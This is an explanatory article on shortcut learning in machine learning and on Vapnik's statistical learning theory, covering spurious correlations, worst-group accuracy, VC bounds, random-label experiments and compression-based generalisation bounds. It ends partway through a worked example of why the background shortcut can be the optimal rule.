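# Statistical learning theory and shortcut learning: why learned models exploit spurious patterns

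## What is a shortcut in a learned model?

Machine learning is a way to get a computer to perform a task by giving it examples instead of step-by-step instructions. In its most common form, supervised learning, each example is an input with a label, such as a photograph labelled "cow" or "camel". A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers agree with the labels. The result is a decision rule, a fixed way of turning any input into an answer. Its users want it to work on photographs that nobody has labelled. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded, describes when a rule that fits its examples will also predict well on new ones from the same source.

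A feature is any property of an input that a model can compute and use. In a photograph of an animal, the animal's outline is a feature, and so is the colour of the ground behind it. The person labelling the photographs wants the model to base its answer on the animal, so the animal's shape is the intended feature. Ordinary training does not enforce that choice, because any feature that correlates with the label will reduce the error. A shortcut is a decision rule that predicts well on data like the training data but fails where the intended rule would still work.

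*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the usual illustration as a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on pictures of cows and camels, in which most of the cows happen to stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low error but then fails on easy photographs of cows on a sandy beach, because its rule amounts to labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

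Real photographs show something similar. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For another seaside picture, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". These three pictures illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is.

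### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Developers typically check a learned rule by shuffling their labelled examples, training on one part (the training set), and measuring accuracy on the rest (the test set). This check assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example in either set is a separate draw from the same probability distribution. This training distribution, P, reflects everything about how the examples came to exist, including which animals people photographed, where, and with what cameras.

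Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike. Arjovsky and colleagues call this "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that both sets would contain similar blends of writers. The mixing discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

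A deployed model receives inputs from a deployment distribution, Q. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one using pictures from camera traps, motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists fix in one place to record wildlife. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures of the same species taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones.

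The background may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, still more than a twofold difference. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between sites, and any of them could contribute. A loss of accuracy under distribution shift is therefore consistent with a shortcut, but finding out which feature the model used takes further work. *WildIng* (2026) combines the same pictures with camera-trap images from the Serengeti to study shifts between regions.

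### Four kinds of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy problem in which a network must tell whether an image contains a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a network of three fully connected layers on these images. It easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but when they changed the positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The network had learned to use the position of each shape to classify it, instead of the shape itself.

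The location rule is not especially simple. Stars and moons each appear at the top and bottom and on the left and right, so the network had to combine vertical and horizontal position to tell them apart.

Geirhos and his co-authors use the example to sort decision rules into four nested sets. The outermost set holds all possible rules, most of them useless. The second holds the rules that fit the training set, the third holds those that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the innermost holds the intended rule, which also works on data from elsewhere. Each row below gives a rule that reaches that level and no further.

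| Rule | Example with stars and moons | Training images | New images from P | Images from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting rule | Look up each training image from memory | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Use the position of the shape | Works | Works | Fails |
| Intended rule | Use the outline of the shape | Works | Works | Works |

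The same images contain another shortcut. The moons are smaller than the stars, so a rule that counts white pixels also separates them. That rule would pass a test that changes only the positions but fail one that varies the sizes. A test on shifted data can therefore rule out a particular shortcut, but passing it does not establish that the model uses the intended feature, because the model may be using another shortcut that still works under this Q.

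A model's architecture also affects which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location shortcut. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than others that fit the data equally well.

The middle rows of the table describe two failures that people often confuse. We can distinguish them by comparing three error rates for a rule *f*: its average error on the training sample (the empirical risk) and its expected errors on P and on Q (the risks on those distributions).

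- Overfitting: the empirical risk is low and the risk on P is high.
- Shortcut: the empirical risk and the risk on P are both low, and the risk on Q is high, although the intended rule would have a low risk on Q.

Testing a rule on fresh examples from P exposes overfitting, and training on more examples usually reduces it. A shortcut also predicts well on fresh examples from P, so the same test makes it look better established. Vapnik's theory bounds the gap between the first two error rates in terms of the capacity of the set of rules, but it does not cover the third.

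### Two meanings of "spurious"

A shortcut depends on a spurious correlation, a term with two senses that are easy to confuse. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give two examples of this. In the first, the phase of the moon and air pollution are correlated in a small sample, but only by accident, and the correlation disappears in a new sample. In the second, the tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night. This correlation is real and lasting because the moon's phase governs both, so a model could predict tides from brightness fairly well.

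Research on shortcuts is mostly about patterns of the second kind, which are real in P but liable to fail elsewhere. The brightness rule, for instance, would fail in a harbour with floodlights. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. The surveys are less strict about the distinction. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists both random sampling noise and imbalance between groups of examples as sources of spurious correlations, though more data from the same source would average out the noise and leave the imbalance unchanged.

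Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, divide the real patterns by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water than other birds. Others come from how the data were collected, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. They call the second kind "sampling-induced", a slightly unfortunate label because it can suggest bad luck in a small sample, when they mean selection bias. Collecting ten times as many pictures in the same way would not remove the pattern.

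They also correct Ye et al.'s definition, which calls the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label. A correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, because its strength in P doesn't show whether it will hold in Q.

### Majority and minority groups

Perfect correlations are hard to study because the training data contain no exceptions. The datasets researchers use most contain a few exceptions. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one of these datasets, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and ducks, count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest.

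The second image task uses CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and attribute. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
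| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

The groups in which the shortcut gives the right answer are the majority groups, and those in which it fails are the minority groups. In the Waterbirds training set, a rule based only on the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) and wrong on the other 240.

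CelebA fits it less well. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be wrong about the largest group in the dataset, women who are not blond. The pattern in the data is one-sided. Because 98% of the men are not blond, being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, but being a woman is only weak evidence either way. Blond men are the only rare group, so they are the group on which a model's errors most need checking.

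Errors on such groups have little effect on average accuracy. Blond men make up 180 of the 19,962 test images in CelebA, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network with empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising average error on the training set. On Waterbirds, the network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, it reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing between two answers.

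The researchers split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably. They then weighted the average accuracy by each group's share of the training data. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and zero on both minority groups. A network that gets 60% of its worst group right is therefore using the bird to some extent, so reliance on a shortcut can be partial.

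Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses as evidence. Researchers have to choose the groups in advance, and a group can be hard for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, such as label errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Even a few errors could matter in a training group of 56 images.

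*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses worst-group error, which is one minus worst-group accuracy, and calls the intended feature the core feature. Other papers use "invariant feature" or "signal" to mean much the same thing.

### Horses, rats and examinations

The problem is older than neural networks. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at public exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in the questioner's body language. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. "Clever Hans effect" is still a common synonym for shortcut learning among machine-learning researchers. Computer-vision researchers have more often used the term "dataset bias", which emphasizes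 the set of images rather than the learner.

A third name, the "tank legend", comes from a story that circulates as a legend, so it is not evidence of anything. In the version in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), the US military tried to train a model to recognise tanks, but the pictures with tanks and those without were taken on days with different weather, and the model learned to respond to the colour of the sky.

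Geirhos and colleagues add a case from comparative psychology. Rats learned to navigate a maze, apparently by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have very poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the person who told it confirmed by email in 2019, so this too is closer to an anecdote than to a published experiment. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, places the experiment in a laboratory at the University of Oxford.

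Their other parallel is from the classroom. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorised the chapter the night before. The examination asks how many elephants Hannibal had, with three numbers to choose from, and Bob gets the better mark. Educational researchers call Bob's approach surface learning and have found that it helps on typical multiple-choice tests but tends to fail on essays. The examination corresponds to the i.i.d. test because its marks depend only on the students' answers, not on how they learned them.

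In each case, an observer assumed that a good score implied the ability the test was meant to measure. Psychologists have long had a rule against this called Morgan's Canon, after Lloyd Morgan, who advised them not to explain an animal's behaviour by higher mental processes if lower ones would do. Geirhos and his co-authors propose the same rule for neural networks, which means excluding shortcut learning before considering other explanations.

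### Who decides what was intended?

All of these definitions depend on the word "intended", but the training data do not contain the intention. In the star-and-moon images, shape and location predict the label equally well, and nothing in the images shows which one the model is meant to use. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Steinmann and colleagues illustrate this with the Waterbirds dataset. If the developer wanted to classify the same images by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature, and relying on the bird's beak and feathers would be the shortcut.

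Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found four criteria that researchers use in practice to decide whether a correlation is spurious, with some papers using more than one. The most common, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation carries over to unseen data. The others were whether it is relevant to the task (104 papers), whether relying on it does harm (80), and whether a human would use it (53). Only 12 papers used a causal definition, which is the one that comes from statistics.

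These criteria can conflict. A birdwatcher trying to identify a distant shape on a lake will reasonably consider the lake, so the human standard permits some use of the background that the relevance standard forbids. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, although their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing. In medicine the human standard may be the wrong one altogether, since a hospital may want a model that finds what doctors overlook.

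Even the most popular criterion depends on which distribution Q is chosen. No correlation holds in every conceivable distribution, so requiring a rule to carry over to all of them would make every correlation spurious. Researchers therefore have to specify which Q matters, but Bell and Wang find that they seldom do. A "natural" shift might mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and the same rule could carry over to the first but not the second.

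A claim that a model has learned a shortcut is therefore incomplete without an intended rule and a distribution on which that rule would have worked. Both are easy to supply in the stars and moons example. Geirhos and his co-authors observe that for most real tasks nobody can write down the intended rule, which is the reason for learning it from examples.

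## What does Vapnik's theory guarantee?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis began developing their theory in Russia in the 1960s. Its central result limits how far a rule's error on the training distribution P can exceed its error on the training sample, and the limit holds for any P.

*An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) describes learning with three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor labels each input. A learning machine must choose, from a set of possible rules, the one that best predicts the supervisor's labels. *Universal Learning Technology* (Vapnik, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who sorts mammograms by whether they show breast cancer. The machine has to match the doctor's answers on new mammograms, but it doesn't have to reach them the way the doctor does.

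The inputs need not determine the supervisor's labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of predicting a person's sex from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best rule misclassifies 40% of them. The standard for a learned rule is therefore the lowest error any rule could achieve, which may be well above zero.

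We can't compute a rule's risk, its expected error on P, because we don't know P. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training sample, in the hope that its risk is also low.

### Why low training error proves nothing by itself

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a rule that has zero empirical risk but does no better than chance on new inputs. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The rule memorises the label of every training example and answers +1 to everything else, so it is wrong on half of all new inputs, however many examples it has memorised.

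The law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches the expected value, still applies to a single rule chosen in advance. An inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding makes this precise. With *n* examples, the chance that the risk and the empirical risk differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). For 10,000 examples, the two agree to within 1.4 percentage points with at least 95% probability.

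ERM, however, chooses its rule after seeing the data. Suppose that 1,000 rules each guess at random between two labels. A given rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labeling ten training examples correctly, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is 62%. ERM would pick such a rule even though its risk is 50%. A held-out test set avoids this problem because developers choose the rule before they see the test examples, so the inequality for a single rule applies.

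A guarantee for ERM has to cover every rule that the machine might have chosen. This requires uniform convergence, which means that as *n* grows, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk anywhere in the set shrinks towards zero. Only gaps where the empirical risk is too low matter. Vapnik's "key theorem" is that uniform convergence is both necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that the risk and empirical risk of the chosen rule both approach the lowest risk available in the set. He concludes that any analysis of ERM must be a worst-case analysis.

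For a finite list of *m* rules, the chance that at least one looks misleadingly good is at most the sum of the separate chances, so we multiply the earlier expression by *m*. The resulting gap grows slowly as the list gets longer, because *m* enters it only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, the gap rises from 1.4 percentage points for one rule to 3.0 for a million.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

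Most useful sets of rules are infinite. A plane, for instance, contains infinitely many straight lines, and each one is a rule that labels the points on one side +1 and the points on the other −1.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis reduced the infinite case to the finite one with an imaginary second sample of the same size, now called a ghost sample. If a rule has similar error rates on two independent samples, both rates are probably close to its risk, so the proof can compare the samples with each other instead of with the unknown risk. Rules that label all 2*n* points in the two samples identically have the same error rates on both, so only the number of distinct labellings matters. That number is at most 2 to the power 2*n*. If the set of rules can produce all of them, the sum of the chances does not shrink as *n* grows, and the argument fails. The sum does go to zero if the number of labellings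 grows only as a power of *n*.

A set of rules shatters a group of points if, for every way of assigning the two labels to them, some rule in the set produces that assignment. The VC dimension, *h*, is the largest number of points the set can shatter.

For lines in the plane, *h* is 3. Three points that form a triangle can be labeled in eight ways, and for each labeling we can draw a line with the +1 points on one side and the −1 points on the other. No arrangement of four points allows this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. Three points on a single line cannot be shattered, but *h* is still 3 because the definition requires only that some group of three can be.

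Once the number of points exceeds *h*, the number of achievable labellings stops doubling with each new point. For *N* points it is at most (e*N*/*h*) to the power *h*. With a VC dimension of 11 and 20,000 points, this bound is about 4 × 10⁴⁰, compared with about 10⁶⁰²⁰ conceivable labellings. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for ERM to be consistent under any distribution. It is also necessary, because if *h* is infinite, ERM has no such guarantee for at least one distribution.

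The VC dimension often grows with the number of adjustable parameters, but a set of rules with only one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives an example that he credits to Levin and Denker. Each rule labels a number *x* according to whether sin(α*x*) is positive, and α is the only parameter. The VC dimension is infinite because we can take as many of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on as we like, label them in any way, and find an α whose digits encode those labels, so that the rule reproduces them all.

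### The bound in numbers

Several versions of the final result exist. In the form that Burges uses, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training sample, for every rule in the set at once:

risk ≤ empirical risk + √( [ *h*(ln(2*n*/*h*) + 1) + ln(4/η) ] / *n* )

For example, a rule might add up ten measurements with adjustable weights and compare the total with a threshold. Each such rule is a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in ten-dimensional space. The set of hyperplanes in *d* dimensions has VC dimension *d* + 1, which is 11 here. We assume 10,000 examples and a confidence level of 95%, which makes η 0.05.

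- 2*n*/*h* is about 1,818, and its natural logarithm is 7.51.
- Adding 1 and multiplying by 11 gives 93.6.
- ln(4/0.05) is 4.4, which brings the total to 97.9.
- Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.099.

If the chosen rule is wrong on 5% of its training examples, its risk is therefore at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. With a million examples, the added term falls to 0.012, so the risk is at most about 6%.

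The formula does not depend on what P looks like or on which features the rule uses. A rule that recognises cows by their pasture gets the same guarantee as one that recognises them by their shape, if both come from the same set and make the same number of training errors. The formula does require the training examples and future inputs to be independent draws from one distribution. In *A Useful Biased Estimator*, a 1999 review of a book by Vapnik, Shalizi calls this assumption "key to the whole exercise" and says that Vapnik does not discuss what to do when it fails.

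The bound is also only an upper limit, and often a loose one. For 10,000 examples, the added term exceeds 1 when *h* is more than about 0.37 times *n*. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. A rule with a vacuous bound can still perform well. Burges's example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It fits any training labels perfectly, so its VC dimension is infinite. An infinite VC dimension removes the guarantee that covers all distributions at once, but the rule may still have a low error rate on a particular distribution.

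### Structural risk minimisation

The two terms on the right of the bound trade off against each other. A larger set of rules usually contains one that fits the training examples better, which lowers the empirical risk, but it also has a larger VC dimension, which raises the other term. Burges compares a learner with too large a set of rules to a botanist with a photographic memory who decides that a new tree is not a tree because it has a different number of leaves from any she has seen. He compares a learner with too small a set to her lazy brother, who thinks that anything green is a tree.

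Vapnik's method for choosing between such extremes is structural risk minimisation. The designer arranges the rules in nested sets of increasing VC dimension and finds the rule with the lowest empirical risk in each set. The designer then adds the term for the set's VC dimension to that risk and keeps the rule with the smallest total.

Suppose the designer could use either ten measurements or a hundred. The best rule using ten is wrong on 12% of the training examples, and the best rule using a hundred is wrong on 2%.

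| Examples | Measurements | VC dimension | Training error | Added term | Upper limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 | 12% | 9.9% | 21.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 101 | 2% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 11 | 12% | 1.2% | 13.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 101 | 2% | 3.3% | 5.3% |

With 10,000 examples the method picks the simpler rule despite its worse training error, and with a million it picks the richer one. The choice can be wrong because it rests on upper limits, and a rule with a higher limit may still have the lower risk.

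### Margins and support vector machines

The VC dimension of a set of hyperplanes need not rise with the number of dimensions if we require a large margin, so inputs with thousands of features don't always need enormous training sets. The margin of a separating hyperplane is the distance from it to the nearest training example. Suppose that all inputs lie within a ball of radius *R*, and that we allow only hyperplanes that keep every example at least a distance Δ away. The VC dimension of that set is then at most 1 plus the smaller of *R*²/Δ² and the number of dimensions, *d*. For a ball of radius 1 and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 101, whether the space has two hundred dimensions or a billion.

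Support vector machines, which Vapnik and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, use this. They map each input into a space with very many features and look there for the hyperplane with the widest margin. A curved boundary described by a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 in 200 variables corresponds to a flat one in a space of about a billion dimensions. The computer doesn't need to calculate a billion coordinates, because the method needs only the inner product of each pair of mapped inputs, a measure of their similarity, which can be computed directly from the original 200 variables. The solution depends on a small number of examples nearest to the boundary, called the support vectors.

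Vapnik presents this as the opposite of Occam's razor, because the method adds features instead of removing them. He reports results from a 2001 competition to predict whether molecules would be active as drugs. Each molecule had 139,351 yes-or-no features, and there were only 1,909 training examples. A support vector machine reached 74.5% accuracy on the test molecules, compared with 68.1% for the winner of the competition.

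The result is striking for so few examples, but the theory may not explain it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf name drug discovery as a field where the independence assumption fails badly, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test. Burges wrote that no existing theory guaranteed good generalisation for support vector machines. One difficulty is that the VC bound requires the set of rules to be fixed before the data are seen, but the margin depends on the data. Other theorems handle observed margins using the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way with a given margin. These theorems have large constants, so the numerical bounds they give are often weak.

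### Networks that can fit random labels

Vapnik advised keeping the VC dimension of neural networks small to avoid overfitting, as he did for other learning machines. But by the mid-2010s, the best image classifiers had many more parameters than training examples and still did well on test sets.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how much such networks could memorise. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained a standard convolutional network with 1,649,402 parameters on these labels, using the same settings as for the true labels. They did the same with a larger network and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The results below are for training without regularisation (techniques that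 discourage overfitting).

| Dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100.0% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100.0% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could even fit images made of random noise. Regularisation did not account for the difference either. Adding random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network already generalised well without them. (There was an exception on the other side: one older architecture, AlexNet, could no longer fit the random labels once the researchers penalised large weights.)

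Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with the images cropped as in the experiment, that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as their network had.

This makes the classical bound useless for these networks. A network that can fit any two-class labelling of its 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. At *h* = *n* the added term is 1.30, so the bound is at least 130% and rules out no error rate. Rademacher complexity, a related measure that averages how well a set of rules can match random labels on the actual inputs, gives no useful bound either, because these networks match random labels almost perfectly.

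One could reply that training explores only a small, simple part of what the network can represent, so the effective set of rules has low capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment counts against this. If the effective set were simple, every rule in it would have a training error close to its risk. Random labels raise the risk to the level of guessing, so the training error would also have been high, but it was almost zero. The same network and training procedure produced a small gap on one set of labels and an enormous gap on the other. The set of rules alone can't explain this difference, because it was the same in both cases.

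### Bounds that depend on the chosen rule

The alternative is to let the guarantee depend on which rule the training procedure found. The simplest version needs only the tools already described. Before seeing the data, we give every rule *f* a weight π(*f*), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. For a finite list, we divided the permitted chance of failure, η, equally among the rules. Now we give each rule a share in proportion to its weight. Rules with large weights get a tight limit, rules with tiny weights get a loose one, and the total chance of failure is still at most η. With probability at least 1 − η:

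risk ≤ empirical risk + √( [ ln(1/π(*f*)) + ln(1/η) ] / 2*n* )

The set can be as large as we like. A natural choice is to weight each rule by the length of the shortest file that describes it, halving the weight for each additional bit. A network that fits its training data and compresses to a small file then has a good guarantee, even if it has millions of parameters.

The file has to be very small for the bound to be useful. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits has an added term of about 0.26. If we store all 1.6 million parameters of the CIFAR-10 network at 32 bits each, the term is about 19. Still, this kind of bound can separate the two cases in the random-label experiment. Fifty thousand random labels with ten options each contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces them typically can't be compressed to a file shorter than that.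 The added term for such a network is at least 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be for random labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one rule to a probability distribution over rules. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, each weight can be specified less precisely, which shortens the description. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) traces how these bounds became useful. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a network trained on handwritten digits with their true labels, but the bound was vacuous when the labels were noise. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues showed with at least 95% confidence that the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 was at most 16.6%.

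Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He holds that learning works best with a very flexible set of rules and a soft inductive bias, his term for a mild preference for simple rules. To show that this is not unique to neural networks, he fits a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but when the data follow a simple curve, it stays close to that curve. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, also reproduces a variant of the random-label experiment in which only some of the labels are wrong. It fits every label, and its test accuracy falls steadily as the share of wrong labels rises.

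Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody had found a formal measure by which these enormous models are simple. Wilson offers compressed length as that measure. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both find that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot explain the results. The new bounds show that a network with more parameters than examples can have a mathematical guarantee. They explain less about why training ends at a compressible network, because researchers compute them from the finished model. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and found that it generalised about as well as a trained one. This suggests that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise. He calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

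Another limitation is that some early versions of these bounds covered only a compressed copy of the network. Wilson answers that the compressed copies often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that more recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters do not depend on compressing them this way.

### Bounds for language models

Researchers have had to adapt the theorems to language models because the words in a text are not independent of each other and the usual measure of error, the number of bits of surprise at each next word, has no upper limit. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that VC and Rademacher bounds, and many PAC-Bayes bounds on a model's weights, are still often vacuous for these models.

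That paper deals with a smaller problem, choosing a prompt for a model whose weights stay fixed. The set of rules is still huge, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 50,000 to the power 20 prompts of 20 tokens. If we give them all equal weight and choose among them using 100 examples, the added term in the formula above is 1.05. The remedy is to give more weight in advance to prompts that are likely to be useful.

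Researchers have not agreed on a successor to the VC dimension. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends non-vacuous bounds to models that learn from automatically checked answers. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) seeks guarantees through surrogate models that are easier to certify. *Escaping Parameter Space* (October 2026) bases its bounds on the quality of a network's internal representations rather than on its parameters. It also cites a position paper whose title describes many generalisation measures for deep learning as "fragile".

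*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how tight such bounds are. Its bounds use the number of distinct features in use inside the model, around ten thousand, instead of the number of parameters, around a billion. The table compares these bounds with the models' loss on the sample and with the loss from guessing every token at random. All figures are in bits per token, and lower is better.

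| Model | Random guessing | Measured loss | Bound from 32,000 samples | Bound from 200,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

The bound for GPT-2 Small is vacuous with the smaller sample and only just informative with the larger one. The larger model, Gemma-2B, has the better guarantee at both sample sizes, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones. A loss of 7.37 bits equals choosing at random among about 165 tokens each time, and 14.84 bits equals choosing among about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000.

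## Why does the guarantee leave room for shortcuts?

In his lecture slides *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, Vapnik says the goal of classical statistics is to identify the unknown function that produced the labels, while the goal of his own theory is only to imitate it.

The slides give both goals as formulas. Let α stand for the parameters of the learned rule, α₀ for those of the true rule, and R for the risk on P.

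- Identification: ‖α − α₀‖ ≤ ε, so the learned rule must be close to the true one.
- Imitation: R(α) − R(α₀) ≤ ε, so the learned rule must predict almost as well as the true one.

Imitation is the weaker requirement because the risk is an average over P. If two rules disagree on 1% of inputs from P, their risks differ by at most one percentage point, however much their answers differ elsewhere.

In his 2005 paper, Vapnik illustrates this with a drawing. The supervisor's rule is a straight line that separates two classes of points, and the learned rule is a curve that looks very different from the line. A classical statistician would reject the curve as an estimate of the line, but Vapnik accepts it because its predictions are not much worse than the supervisor's.

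Vapnik had a practical reason for aiming at good prediction instead of the true function. Many different functions can explain the same data well, and finding the one closest to the truth takes much more information than finding one that predicts well. Cherkassky goes further in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, arguing that nobody can estimate a true model from finite data, though they can still find one that predicts well. Vapnik compares the two goals to two positions in the philosophy of science. Realists think science should find the real laws of nature, while instrumentalists think it should create instruments for dealing with nature, especially for predicting it.

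By the instrumentalist standard, a shortcut is a success as long as the inputs come from P.

### When the shortcut is the best rule

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, and both are equally common. In 95% of photographs from P, the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels). The visible shape indicates the right animal in only 90% of photographs, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Given the animal, the two features are independent.

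A rule that uses only the background is therefore wrong 5% of the time, and one that uses only the shape is wrong 10% of the time. To see whether the best combination of the two does better than either alone, we convert each feature's reliability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of being right to its chance of being wrong.

- Background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- Shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

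The best possible rule under P adds up the log-odds for each animal and chooses the animal with the larger total. If the background and the shape point to the same animal, the rule chooses it. If they conflict, the rule follows the background, because its log-odds are 2.94 and the shape's are 2.20, and this choice is right in about 68% of those photographs. The shape therefore never changes the answer, and the rule gives the same results as following the background alone.

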